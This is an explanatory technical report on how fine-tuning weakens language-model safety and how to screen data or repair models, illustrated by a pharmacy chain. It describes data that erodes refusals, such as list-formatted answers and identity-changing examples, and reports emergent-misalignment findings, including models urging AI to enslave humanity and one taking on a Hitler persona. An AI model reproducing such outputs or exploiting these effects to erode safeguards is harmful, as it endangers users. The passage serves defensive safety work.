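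Because each token depends on those before it, an answer that opens with "I can't help with that" will probably continue as a refusal, and one that opens with "Here are the steps" will probably continue as a list of steps. Safety training can therefore succeed by changing little more than how an answer begins. Suppose a model begins its answers to 5 per cent of dangerous requests by complying, and always continues as it began. If fine-tuning on direct, cooperative answers raises that figure to 40 per cent, the model will fulfil eight times as many dangerous requests, even if nothing else has changed.

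Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Qi and others, which found that alignment acts mainly on the first tokens of an answer. In one experiment, pretrained models without safety training became much safer when the researchers started their answers with words such as "I cannot". This also fits the finding that fine-tuning a model on its own answers does less damage, since those answers already begin as the model would begin them.

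But safety does not always depend on the opening, because a model that reasons before it answers has more than one chance to correct a problem. Roh and colleagues also trained two of their audio models on examples that included written-out reasoning, and compliance with the harmful requests in AdvBench rose by less than one percentage point. In one case, the model's reasoning began with a plan for an explicit answer, then revised the plan to leave out the explicit parts.

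A changed opening is not always dangerous either. The single-letter answers that Vishnubhotla and colleagues observed replaced refusals with something useless rather than harmful.

### A few directions in the weights

Several researchers have argued for a third explanation, that refusal depends on a small number of directions in the space of the model's weights and that ordinary task training overwrites them. This space has billions of dimensions, one for each weight, and training moves the model from one point in it to another.

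Wang and colleagues tracked this movement during training:

1. They trained one copy of a model on harmful answers and subtracted the original weights from the result. This gave a "danger direction", V. Preference training on safer answers gave a "safety direction" in the same way.
2. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless examples from Dolly and compared its weights at each step t, θₜ, with the original weights, θ₀.
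3. They calculated how far the model had moved along each direction:

movement at step t = (θₜ − θ₀) · V / ‖V‖

The dot is the inner product, which is large when the two lists of numbers point the same way, and ‖V‖ is the length of V.

The model moved steadily along the danger direction and hardly at all along the safety direction. Its safety score, assigned by a reward model, at first fell only from about 5 to 4, then collapsed to below 1 even as the movement slowed. Wang and colleagues compare this to leaving a "safe basin", a region where a model's weights can change while the model stays safe. If the pattern is general, a reassuring test early in training is weak evidence that the finished model is safe.

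The experiment does not prove that movement in this direction caused the collapse. The danger direction and the Dolly model both came from supervised fine-tuning, while the safety direction came from preference training, so some of the overlap may reflect the shared training method. Moving the original model's weights directly along the danger direction did make it less safe, which is stronger evidence that the direction affects safety.

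Roh and colleagues looked for a similar direction in the numbers a model computes while processing a request. They averaged these numbers separately for requests the original model refused and requests it answered, and treated the difference between the averages as a refusal signal. Across three versions of Audio Flamingo 3, the signal in a late layer fell from about 186 to 34 to 8 as compliance rose from 7.7 to 20.2 to 32.1 per cent. The signal tracked compliance much less closely in Qwen2.5-Omni. Training on transcripts left a slightly stronger signal than training on speech (about 42 against 37), yet compliance was higher (16.4 against 9.4 per cent). The original Qwen2.5-Omni had answered only one of the 520 requests, so its average for answered requests came from a single example.

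**Whether safety can be separated from ability.** If safety had directions of its own, an engineer could split any update into two parts:

update = part that affects safety + part that improves the task

Ponkshe and colleagues (2025), as Seth and colleagues report, found that updates for safety and for capability are not linearly separable. Removing the part of a fine-tuning update that harms safety therefore also removes some of what the customer wanted. This is a problem for several repair methods, which depend on being able to delete that part to protect refusals without hurting the task.

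*SAFE-DRIFT* (2026), a paper on choosing training examples, describes a similar problem with truthfulness and bias. When the researchers trained a model to answer medical exam questions, most of the examples that improved its accuracy also pushed it in directions that affected truthfulness and bias. They measured this entanglement at 0.77. Entanglement is not always harmful, since fine-tuning improved the behaviour they were trying to protect in one of their four settings.

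The two sides of this dispute are closer than they appear, because a few directions could matter most for refusal and still be useful for other tasks. There is reasonable evidence that safety is concentrated in a few directions, but only weak evidence that anyone can isolate it completely.

### Training that rewards compliance

Every example in an ordinary instruction dataset pairs a request with an answer that fulfils it, so a model could learn to fulfil whatever it is asked. Qi and colleagues proposed this tension between helpfulness and harmlessness as a second possible cause. It would explain why broad instruction data such as Dolly weakens safety so much. It also fits their finding that adding examples of refusals to Alpaca reduced the harm but did not eliminate it.

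The same can happen with customer service data. *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested open models of up to 8 billion parameters before and after training them on 5,000 pairs of real messages from a booking support service. On average, the models gave strong refusals to 42.6 per cent of SORRY-Bench's harmful requests before this training and to less than 10 per cent afterwards.

However, the damage in that study was worst when the messages still contained personal data. Removing a customer's name does not make an answer less compliant, so something besides compliance must have contributed. Compliance alone also does not explain why maths data hardly affected refusals, since a worked solution fulfils a request as fully as an answer in Dolly does.

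The clearest counterexample is Audio Flamingo 3, which Roh and colleagues trained on the same harmless questions and answers in two forms. The spoken version raised the model's compliance with harmful requests from 7.7 to 20.2 per cent, while the written version lowered it to 2.1 per cent, even though both rewarded compliance equally. The researchers' explanation is that this model represents speech very differently from text, and that its developers had taught it to refuse mainly through text.

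### What the dataset can and cannot predict

None of the four explanations fits all the results, and more than one may apply to the same model, but they support some rough predictions. Training on a broad collection of instructions is riskier than training on a narrow set of maths problems. Risk also rises with personal data, high learning rates, and examples that resemble harmful requests in the model's embeddings, even if those examples look innocent to a reader.

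The booking service is the closest published case to the pharmacy chain. The chain's 500 exchanges are also customer messages, and they probably contain names and prescriptions. The chain should therefore expect some loss of safety, remove the personal details and start with a modest learning rate.

The chain cannot predict how large the loss will be. Training on the same code dataset led to a loss of 0.3 points in one model and 64.5 in another, so results from a different model, even a similar one, cannot replace testing. The chain has to measure refusals on the exact version it plans to release, using more than one set of harmful requests, and repeat the tests whenever it changes the base model, the data or the training settings.

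A customised model also needs safety tests for its own subject. In one case study, Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 past loan decisions to help assess credit risk. The quality of its decisions improved, and its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5 to 87.5 per cent. But on requests designed to provoke unfair lending, the share of answers that used traits such as sex or religion to justify a decision rose from 66.7 to 95.8 per cent. A general safety test would have missed both the original model's unfairness and the increase after training.

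## Selecting and screening the training data

The pharmacy chain's staff wrote the 500 exchanges to serve customers, and nobody checked at the time whether they would make good training examples. Many will contain names, some will contain mistakes, and a few may weaken the model's refusals for reasons that no reader could spot. The chain should deal with these problems before it trains the model.

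### Source, consent and personal data

The chain first has to establish that it may use the exchanges for training. A customer who asked about a repeat prescription did not thereby agree to this use. European and British data protection law gives health information extra protection, so the chain needs both a legal basis for the new use and a specific ground for handling health data, such as explicit consent. The licences of downloaded datasets may forbid commercial use, and many AI providers restrict what customers may train with their models' output.

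The next step is to remove personal data, because a model can memorise what it trains on. In the booking-service study, the loss of safety was also worst when the messages still contained personal data. Software can find phone numbers and prescription numbers because they follow regular patterns, but it may miss a remark such as "my son is the only boy at his school with an insulin pump", so a person should read the results. Details that affect the answer have to stay. If the right dose depends on a customer's age or pregnancy, deleting that fact leaves an answer that looks wrong. The chain should do all this before it sends the data to an outside host.

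### Quality and content

A pharmacist should then compare every answer with the current leaflet. At four minutes each, 500 exchanges take about 33 hours, which is manageable for a dataset this small. Duplicates should be removed, since each copy adds to the training loss again. Answers that depend on last year's stock or opening hours should also be removed, because retrieval handles those details better. Training on facts that are new to the model can also make it more likely to produce false information.

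The next step is to screen the data for harmful content, usually with a safety classifier. Choi, Du and Li (2024), in *Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, measured how much this screening can achieve. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on 3,000 question-and-answer pairs, 30 per cent of which were labelled harmful, and the model gave harmful answers to 40.9 per cent of test questions. It scored almost the same on helpfulness as a model trained only on harmless pairs.

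The researchers' own filter uses the model's embeddings to find the directions along which the examples vary most. It then removes the examples that lie far out along those directions, using a cut-off tuned on 100 labelled examples. This reduced the harmfulness score to 29.6, while removing every pair with a harmful label reduced it only to 32.0. Some of the remaining harmfulness may have come from the original model, but filtering with perfect labels clearly did not make the training safe.

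Companies that host fine-tuning also screen the data their customers upload, though determined users can evade that screening.

### Harmless examples that do the most damage

Content filters screen text by its meaning, which can be a poor guide to the effect of training on it. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, removed openly harmful entries from Alpaca and Dolly, then looked for the remaining examples that did the most damage. They used two methods, both starting from ten harmful requests with harmful answers.

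One method picks the examples whose embeddings most resemble those of the harmful answers. The other compares gradients. An example's gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, that determines how a training step on that example changes the model. The score is

score = g(example) · g(harmful answers) − g(example) · g(refusals)

where g is the gradient, averaged over the ten cases for the harmful answers and for refusals of the same requests. A high score means that training on the example changes the model much as training on harmful answers would. The researchers calculated g from only the first ten tokens of each answer, because these often show whether the model is refusing.

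Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned on 100 examples at a time and then sent the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench. Before fine-tuning, the model fulfilled none of them. The figures are averages over five runs.

| 100 training examples | Harmful requests fulfilled |
|---|---|
| Alpaca, lowest gradient scores | 3.8% |
| Alpaca, random | 13.0% |
| Alpaca, random requests for lists | 39.4% |
| Alpaca, random, with the answers rewritten as lists | 55.5% |
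| Alpaca, random maths questions | 56.3% |
| Openly harmful examples | 65.8% |
| Alpaca, highest gradient scores | 66.5% |
| Alpaca, embeddings closest to harmful answers | 71.0% |

Answers rewritten as lists show most clearly why content filters fail. The researchers changed only the layout of ordinary answers, for instance by putting "1." at the start, and the model trained on them fulfilled four times as many harmful requests. A filter that checks meaning would pass both versions. He and colleagues suggest that such examples teach the model to begin with a first step instead of an apology, which fits the theory that safety depends heavily on an answer's opening words.

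The maths result is harder to reconcile with Seth and colleagues' finding that maths was the least damaging kind of data. The search for unusually harmful examples cannot fully explain the difference, because 100 random school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset also raised fulfilment to 41.0 per cent. The two teams used different models, and He and colleagues trained for five epochs instead of one. Customisers should therefore not assume that any format is safe, or dangerous, for every model.

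Choosing the lowest-scoring GSM8K problems cut fulfilment to 19.4 per cent. Accuracy on new problems was 19.2 per cent, compared with 21.0 per cent after random selection and 18.4 per cent before training. The model may therefore have learned less from the safer problems. However, the 1.8-point gap between the two selections is only slightly larger than the typical variation between runs, and the researchers describe the scores as similar.

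### Scoring every example

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GradShield*, turn gradient comparison into a complete screening procedure. They take a harmful request and compare the model's scores for two possible first words of its answer: "I", as in "I can't help", and "Sure". The risk score for each training example is

risk = g(training loss on the example) · g(score for "I" − score for "Sure")

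Training moves the weights against the gradient of the loss, so a large positive result means training on the example would make "Sure" more likely relative to "I". The researchers found a single harmful request was enough to calculate reliable scores. Scoring the whole dataset takes about as long as one epoch of training.

The procedure sets the cut-off as follows.

1. Fine-tune on all the data and test the model. If it meets the required safety level, remove nothing.
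2. Otherwise, score every example. The software fits either one bell curve or two to the scores, depending on whether the risky examples form a separate cluster, and uses the result to choose a first cut-off.
3. Remove the examples above the cut-off, train the original model again on the rest, and test both safety and the task.
4. If the model is still unsafe, lower the cut-off. If it is safe but does the task badly, raise it. If no version passes both tests within a fixed number of rounds, reject the job.

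The main experiments trained Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 examples of summarising conversations, mixed with 100 examples that weaken safety. The table shows the share of harmful requests the model fulfilled afterwards.

| Protection | Direct harmful answers added | Toxic conversations added | Examples changing the assistant's identity added |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 16% | 75% |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | 75% | 21% | 29% |
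| Llama Guard filter | 7% | 11% | 53% |
| Extra safety examples | 93% | 0% | 8% |
| GradShield | 1% | 6% | 1% |

Llama Guard worked well on direct harmful answers but poorly on the identity examples, which contain nothing openly harmful. GradShield kept fulfilment low in all three cases. It also preserved the benefit of the training. Summary scores rose from 0.34 for the original model to between 0.51 and 0.53, about the same as without filtering. Accuracy on two sets of science questions fell slightly, from 97 to 94 per cent on the easier set and from 81 to 79 per cent on the harder one.

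These tests all included examples the researchers knew were damaging. The pharmacy chain's case is different, because its exchanges may each do a little harm and form no separate cluster to remove. The procedure also uses the safety test to choose the cut-off, so the chain would need new questions to check the final model.

Wang and colleagues address the case where all the data is harmless. Their score uses the danger and safety directions that they built to track models during training:

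risk = sum over weight matrices of (update · danger direction − update · safety direction)

The update is the change that one training step on the example would make to a matrix. The software scales every update to the same magnitude because short answers would otherwise tend to score high, whether or not they do more damage.

To test the scores, the researchers ranked the examples in a dataset, took five groups of 1,000 from the highest risk to the lowest, and trained a separate model on each group. If a ranking works, harm should fall steadily from one group to the next. The table shows the share of harmful requests that Qwen3-8B fulfilled after training on groups from Dolly.

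| Ranking method | Highest risk | Second | Third | Fourth | Lowest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 71.3% | 29.5% | 10.2% | 7.3% | 2.6% |
| He and colleagues' gradient score | 3.5% | 28.9% | 38.7% | 22.4% | 15.6% |

Harm fell steadily in ten of twelve tests of the new score, but in only one of six tests of the older gradient method. In these tests, the older method rated the least damaging group as the most dangerous. He et al. designed it to find extreme examples for Llama 2, so its success there does not show that it can reliably rank a whole dataset or work for another model.

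The new scores transferred well from Qwen3-8B to the larger Qwen3-32B, where the share of harmful requests fulfilled ranged from 28.9 per cent after training on the riskiest group to 2.0 per cent after training on the safest. When the researchers used Qwen's scores to choose data for Llama-3.1-8B, the groups kept the same order of risk, but the model trained on the safest group still fulfilled 28.0 per cent. A low score means that an example is less risky than others in the same dataset, and does not guarantee a safe model.

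Wang and colleagues rank examples without setting a cut-off, and their main tests measure safety, not task performance. A customiser would have to try several cut-offs and measure both at each one. Building the two directions also requires preference data and a set of harmful answers, which few small companies will have. Both scoring methods need access to the model's weights, so a customer of a hosted model has to rely on the provider to run them.

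### When a narrow fault spreads

The pharmacist's check for wrong answers is also a safety measure, because training on one kind of bad answer can cause bad behaviour on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on requests for programming help, paired with answers containing security flaws the user had not asked for and the assistant did not mention.

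According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary of the published paper, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time, which the original rarely did. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20 per cent of a chosen set of questions unrelated to code, while the original gave none. Some answers proposed that AI should enslave humanity, and others gave violent advice. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

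Two control datasets helped narrow down the cause. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither produced broad misalignment in the original tests. Betley and colleagues concluded that the flawed code mattered less than what it implied about the assistant, since providing such code to a teacher who asks for it doesn't imply bad intent.

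Dubiński, Betley and colleagues later found in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that the teaching data was less harmless than it had seemed. When they worded the test questions like the teaching requests, GPT-4.1 models trained on that data gave misaligned answers 7.1 per cent of the time. The rate was near zero for models trained on secure code and only 0.3 per cent for GPT-4o models trained on the teaching data.

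Even harmless training examples can cause misalignment. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, produced some emergent misalignment by training GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on popular tastes had no such effect. Neither set contains the harmful material that content filters are designed to remove.

### Personas and how to flag them

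One explanation is that a model learns many characters in pretraining, and that fine-tuning can make an unpleasant one more prominent. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o, a pattern in the model's internal numbers that makes its answers more misaligned when strengthened. In pretraining documents, the feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters.

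Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening single features in aligned models produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent, and adjusting them in misaligned models brought the rates nearly back to normal. This is good evidence that the features affect behaviour. The researchers also searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

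Persona vectors apply the same idea to screening data, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. A practitioner describes a trait in words, such as sycophancy, and software collects the model's internal numbers when it shows the trait and when it does not. The vector is the difference between the two averages:

persona vector = average with the trait − average without it

The software then measures how far each training example departs from the original model along that vector. An example that departs far towards sycophancy is likely to make the model more sycophantic, even if the text looks harmless. The practitioner can also add the vector during training, so that the weights do not have to change in that direction to fit the data.

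Vetter and colleagues' steering results support the theory behind persona vectors, but they do not show how many bad examples such a screen would catch in a company's files. The method can also screen only for traits someone thought to describe. The pharmacy chain could screen for sycophancy and carelessness about doses, then have a pharmacist read the highest-scoring exchanges.

### Inoculation prompting

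Sometimes an organisation cannot remove the bad examples without losing most of its data. Inoculation prompting keeps these examples but adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour. Tan and colleagues put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every training example and removed it when they used the model. This greatly reduced the emergent misalignment caused by training on insecure code, unpopular tastes, and examples of cheating on tests.

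Adding an instruction that mentions the fault may protect the model by lowering the training loss on bad answers. If the instruction raises the probability of a token in a bad answer from 0.01 to 0.5, the token's loss falls from about 4.6 to 0.7, which leaves less loss to reduce by changing the model's general behaviour. A similar-looking instruction that did not mention the fault had no protective effect.

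However, the inoculated models still wrote insecure code without the instruction. A pharmacy that used this method when training an assistant on exchanges with wrong doses might prevent it from becoming broadly malicious, but the assistant might still give wrong doses.

The broader misalignment can also return. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on about 3,000 ordinary examples mixed with 90 answers that matched facts about Hitler's life, such as a fondness for Wagner. When a question used the same unusual format as those 90 answers, the model gave its name as Hitler 31 per cent of the time. Inoculation reduced this to 1 per cent or less in seven of ten training runs, but restoring the instruction raised it to nearly 100 per cent. Even an instruction with the opposite meaning, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", often brought the persona back. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned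 Neologisms* (2026) reports similar failures for a related method that uses an invented word as the warning.

Other remedies can also leave misalignment that standard tests miss. When Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful answers, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time in standard tests, even when 90 per cent of the data was insecure code. But when told to format its answers as code, a model trained on a mixture with only 20 per cent insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3 per cent of the time. Training on 10,000 helpful answers after the insecure code worked better, leaving a rate of 0.41 per cent under the same instruction.

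Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, improved the method by keeping the inoculating instruction on the faulty examples but using ordinary instructions for a small set they were confident was clean. These clean examples made up 5 per cent of the data, and repeating them raised their share of training to 25 per cent. In all six experiments, including one on dangerous medical advice, the resulting models showed the fault unprompted less often than models trained with standard inoculation. On average, they also kept more of the wanted behaviour.

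Mistaking a faulty example for a clean one did much more damage than the reverse, so a reviewer who is unsure should leave an example out of the clean set. Training entirely on clean examples still gave the lowest average rate of unwanted behaviour. The pharmacy chain can correct 500 exchanges by hand, so it has little need for inoculation. Inoculation makes more sense for a company with a million support messages, which is too many for anyone to read.

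### Adding safety examples

Clean data may contain no dangerous requests, and the obvious remedy is to add some. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added between 100 and 2,000 harmful requests with safe answers, mostly refusals, to 20,000 general examples from Alpaca. They fine-tuned three pretrained models on these mixtures.

When trained without added safety examples, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe answers to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples, or roughly 3 to 5 per cent of the data, made its answers much less harmful and barely changed its scores on three general question-answering tests. But with 2,000 safety examples, it was over-cautious on more than half of 50 harmless questions from XSTest, such as how to kill weeds.

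Models trained on examples worded as questions, such as "How do I break into a house?", were more likely to obey harmful instructions than models trained on examples worded as instructions, such as "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house".

The right proportion of safety examples depends on what else is in the dataset. The well-known 3 per cent figure comes from models with no earlier safety training, and later results do not support a fixed percentage. In the GradShield experiments, extra safety examples cut fulfilment of harmful requests from 16 per cent to zero when the other added data was mildly harmful, but only from 98 to 93 per cent when it was extremely harmful.

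Three per cent of the chain's 500 exchanges would be only 15 examples, too few to cover self-harm, overdoses and requests to change a prescription in the ways customers might phrase them. The chain could start with 50 such requests answered with refusals and 50 similar harmless ones answered in full, then use its paired tests to compare training with different numbers of these examples. The original model could draft the refusals for a pharmacist to correct, since Fraser and colleagues found that training on a model's own answers did less damage.

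### The held-out set and the record

The chain should set aside test data after removing duplicates and before writing any safety examples. All the messages from one customer should go on the same side of the split, or nearly the same question may appear in both the training and test data. Different people should write the dangerous test questions and the safety examples, because a model can learn to refuse particular wordings. Bianchi and colleagues, for example, tested their models on harmful requests from different sources than their safety examples.

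One part of the test data can guide choices such as the cut-off and the number of safety examples, but a second part should stay unused until the release decision. Dubiński and colleagues' results suggest also putting some unrelated, dangerous questions into the same format as the training examples, with the same system prompt, as a precaution. For the chain, that means messages that open like a typical stock enquiry and then ask for something else.

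The chain should record each example's source and legal basis, what the reviewers changed, which filters and cut-offs they used, and how many examples each step removed. The record should also include a fingerprint of the final data file, so that an auditor can match the file to the model. If a customer later withdraws consent, or a leaflet turns out to have contained a wrong dose, the chain can find the affected exchanges and the models trained on them.

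## Training methods that preserve safety, and repairs afterwards

Careful data selection reduces the damage from fine-tuning but does not guarantee a safe model. A customiser can also change how the model trains, edit its weights afterwards, or adjust it while it runs. Seth and colleagues sort more than thirty published methods into four families.

| Family | When it acts | What the customiser needs | Time | What it produces |
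|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained training | During fine-tuning | The original model, the training data and control of the training software | Hours | A new fine-tuned model |
| Weight repair | After fine-tuning | The fine-tuned model and two reference models | Seconds | An edited model |
| Unlearning | After fine-tuning | The fine-tuned model, examples to suppress and examples to keep | Up to hours | An edited model |
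| Steering | At use | Access to the model's internal numbers, and harmful and harmless prompts | Minutes to set up | Unchanged weights, with software that adjusts the model as it runs |

Customers of a hosted model need the provider's help to use any of these methods, because all of them require control over training or access to the model's internals.

### Penalising change during training

Since the task loss does not cover refusals, the most direct remedy is to add a term that does:

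total loss = task loss + λ × divergence from the original model on safety prompts

The safety prompts are requests the model should decline. During training, the software runs both the original model and the model in training on these prompts and compares the probabilities they give to each possible next token. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

divergence = Σ p log(p / q)

where p is the original model's probability for a token, q is the new model's, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Suppose the original answers a dangerous request with "I", as in "I can't help", with probability 0.98, and with "Sure" with probability 0.02. If fine-tuning has moved these to 0.60 and 0.40, the divergence is 0.42. The number λ sets how much that counts against the gain on the task.

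The customiser needs a set of safety prompts and enough memory to keep the original model loaded, but does not need to write any refusals, because the original model's probabilities serve as the target. However, the penalty mainly preserves behaviour on the kinds of request in the set, and it also preserves any bad answers the original model gave.

LISA, a related method, alternates between task data and safety data and penalises large changes to the weights. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) compares it with several other methods on Llama-3.2-1B. The training data contained nine parts school maths, one part harmful answers and one part safety examples, to simulate a well-meaning customer who had failed to filter out some harmful examples.

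| Method | Safe answers to harmful requests | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on the mixture | 73.9% | 35.0% |
| LISA | 83.9% | 16.7% |
| Limits on the first tokens | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Safe LoRA | 76.4% | 34.3% |
| Discarding examples a safety classifier flags | 83.3% | 35.6% |
| Weighting each segment of an answer | 86.1% | 35.1% |

LISA made the model safer but halved its score on the task it was supposed to learn.

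**Limits on the first tokens.** If safety depends mostly on how an answer begins, a customiser could apply the penalty only there. The method in the table strongly penalises changes to the probabilities of an answer's first five tokens and leaves the rest freer to change. It needs a copy of the original model but no safety prompts, since it applies the penalty to the customer's own examples.

The five-token limit did badly on both measures. The researchers think the penalty kept the model from learning maths, which is plausible because a worked solution may need a different opening from the one the original model would give. They also found that a harmful answer with a longer harmless opening could get past the limit. However, they were testing a competitor to their own method on one very small model, so the result justifies caution about first-token limits but doesn't prove that they always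 fail.

### Removing the part of an update that harms safety

Instead of penalising all change, a customiser can try to block only the change that weakens refusals. Imagine a model with two weights, where the first axis improves the task and the second improves safety. Fine-tuning produces the update (3, −2), which improves the task by 3 and reduces safety by 2. Projection removes the part of the update that lies along the safety direction s:

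new update = update − (update · s) s

With s = (0, 1), the inner product is −2, so the new update is (3, 0). It leaves safety unchanged and keeps the whole task gain.

That result depends on the two axes being independent. Suppose the task improves fastest in the direction (0.8, −0.6), so that part of the improvement requires moving against safety. The original update then improves the task by 3 × 0.8 + (−2) × (−0.6) = 3.6. After projection the gain is only 3 × 0.8 = 2.4, a third less. If the task direction were (0.8, 0.6), the same projection would raise the gain from 1.2 to 2.4, because the part of the update that reduced safety had also been hurting the task. Either could happen in a real model, so a customiser has to measure task performance again after any projection.

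Safe LoRA applies this idea to the finished LoRA update. It subtracts the weights of the pretrained model from those of the aligned model, treats the difference as the direction of safety training, and projects the update onto it. The customiser needs both versions of the model, which many open-weight developers publish, but no safety data or further training. In the test above, Safe LoRA raised the safety score by 2.4 points and lowered the maths score by 0.7 points.

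Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, use a penalty instead of a strict projection. They first run harmful and harmless prompts through the original model and identify several directions in its internal numbers that control refusal. They then leave the model's weights alone and train small added modules that edit those internal numbers. The loss is

total loss = task loss + λ × average squared size of the edit along the refusal directions

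In the two-weight example, this might shrink the safety part of the update from −2 to −0.5 instead of removing it. The modules can still use the refusal directions somewhat if the task benefits enough.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on three harmless datasets. The table compares ordinary LoRA with RefusalGuard.

| Training data | AdvBench requests fulfilled, LoRA | AdvBench requests fulfilled, RefusalGuard | Task accuracy, LoRA | Task accuracy, RefusalGuard |
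|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 36.0% | 3.5% | 81.0% | 79.3% |
| Medical questions | 35.0% | 4.0% | 79.2% | 77.5% |
| General instructions | 37.0% | 4.8% | 82.7% | 80.4% |

The loss of about two points on the task is small relative to the gain in safety. A further test suggests that this gain came from the penalty rather than the added modules. With the modules but no penalty (λ = 0), the model fulfilled 41 per cent of harmful requests. At λ = 0.1 it fulfilled 12 per cent, and its task score fell only from 78.1 to 77.2. At λ = 0.5 it fulfilled 7 per cent, but its task score fell to 74.9, so a mild penalty gave most of the benefit. Asif and Amiri did not test whether the protected models refused more harmless requests, which is a likely side effect of preserving everything connected with refusal.

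### Weighting each segment of an answer

A long training answer may be harmless apart from one dangerous paragraph. A filter has to keep or discard the whole example, whereas *Shape it Up!* describes a loss that treats each segment separately. A safety classifier reads the answer up to the end of each segment and gives a score v between 0 and 1 for how safe it is so far. The loss for the segment is

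segment loss = v × ordinary loss + (1 − v) × λ × divergence from the original model

The model is trained to imitate a safe segment with v = 0.95 at almost full weight. For a segment with v = 0.05, training mostly keeps the model close to what the original would have written. The customiser needs the original model and a good safety classifier. The classifier has to read every answer many times, but the customiser can do all the scoring once before training and store the scores.

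In the maths test, the model trained with segment weighting gave safe answers to only nine more of the 330 harmful requests than the model trained with filtering, which discards the flagged examples. It was also slightly worse at maths. But segment weighting was much less sensitive to a poor classifier. On a dataset containing only harmful answers, switching to a classifier that missed more of them reduced the safety score by 22.9 points with filtering and 3.8 points with segment weighting.

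The method can do little for a company whose data is already clean. On ordinary maths problems, the classifier's score stays near 1 throughout, so the formula reduces to the ordinary loss. The method would therefore not prevent drift caused by the style or format of the pharmacy chain's 500 exchanges.

### Adding safety back to the weights

After training, a customiser can try to restore what the model lost. One common repair starts by subtracting the weights of one reference model from those of a better-aligned version:

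τ = θ_aligned − θ_base

The result, τ, is a safety vector, a list of the changes that extra safety training made to every weight. Adding it to the drifted model gives

θ_repaired = θ_drifted + α τ

where α controls the strength. Suppose the drifted model sits at (3, −2) from the original in the two-weight example, and τ is (−0.5, 2). At α = 1 the repaired model is at (2.5, 0), with safety back to normal and a small loss on the task. At α = 2 it is at (2, 2), which is less useful and more cautious than the original ever was.

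The repair takes seconds because the software only adds and subtracts, but the customiser has to obtain or train the aligned reference. Seth and colleagues made theirs by giving the original instruction-following model further preference training on helpful and harmless answers. Their vector therefore adds safety training that the original never had, so a repaired model may refuse more than the original did.

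**Selective merging.** Adding the same vector to every layer also changes layers that fine-tuning did not damage. SafeMERGE, which Seth and colleagues include in their library, checks each fine-tuned layer against the safety direction. If a layer has moved too far from that direction, SafeMERGE blends in weights from the aligned model. It leaves the other layers unchanged.

Seth and colleagues compared these repairs on a clinical assistant. They had fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors, and the resulting model answered questions such as how to make illegal drugs.

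| Version | HarmBench requests declined | AdvBench requests declined | Medical exam questions correct | Repair time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.0% | 96.0% | 52.5% | – |
| Fine-tuned | 57.5% | 81.5% | 50.6% | – |
| Safety vector, α = 0.2 | 72.0% | 86.5% | 50.0% | 2.9 seconds |
| RESTA, another vector method | 60.0% | 76.5% | 46.5% | 16.6 seconds |
| SafeMERGE | 72.0% | 92.0% | 53.1% | 4.3 seconds |

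SafeMERGE did best, but restored only about half of the lost refusals on HarmBench. RESTA made the model worse on two of the three measures. In a separate run with the safety vector at full strength, refusals fell to 13.5 per cent and exam accuracy to 20.7 per cent, below the 25 per cent expected from random guessing on four-option questions. A large enough change to the weights damages everything the model does, including its refusals, so the strength has to be tuned, which takes longer than the few seconds needed for the edit itself.

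**Unlearning** uses further training to make particular answers less likely. The customiser supplies a set of harmful answers, along with ordinary answers to preserve the model's other abilities. In negative preference optimisation, a common version, the software lowers the probability of each harmful answer relative to a fixed copy of the model, and makes smaller adjustments once the answer has become unlikely. Unlearning suits a company that can specify exactly what went wrong, but it is harder to use against a general weakening of refusals because nobody can list every dangerous answer.

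### Steering and prompts at the time of use

Steering changes the numbers a model computes while answering and leaves its weights unchanged. *Locking Down the Finetuned LLMs Safety* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes one such method, SafetyLock.

1. Run pairs of safe and unsafe answers through the original model and record the output of each attention head, a component that combines information from different parts of the text.
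2. Train a small classifier on each head to tell the safe answers from the unsafe ones, and select the heads where this works best. For Llama-3-8B they used 24.
3. For each selected head, calculate the average difference between its output on safe and unsafe answers.
4. Add a multiple of that difference to the head's output whenever a fine-tuned version of the model writes a token.

The first three steps take 2 to 10 minutes and need only the original model. The researchers found that fine-tuning hardly moved these directions, so the company can reuse the result on every model it fine-tunes from that original. An operator can adjust the steering strength without retraining. Zhu and colleagues reported that steering cut harmful answers from 60 per cent to below 1 per cent in models trained on toxic data, while the share of ordinary requests answered fell only from 99.4 to 98.1 per cent.

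Seth and colleagues combined steering with a weight repair in their finance case, where the credit-risk assistant had become more likely to justify loan decisions on the basis of sex or religion.

| Version | General harmful requests declined | Unfair lending requests declined | Answers relying on protected traits | Decision quality |
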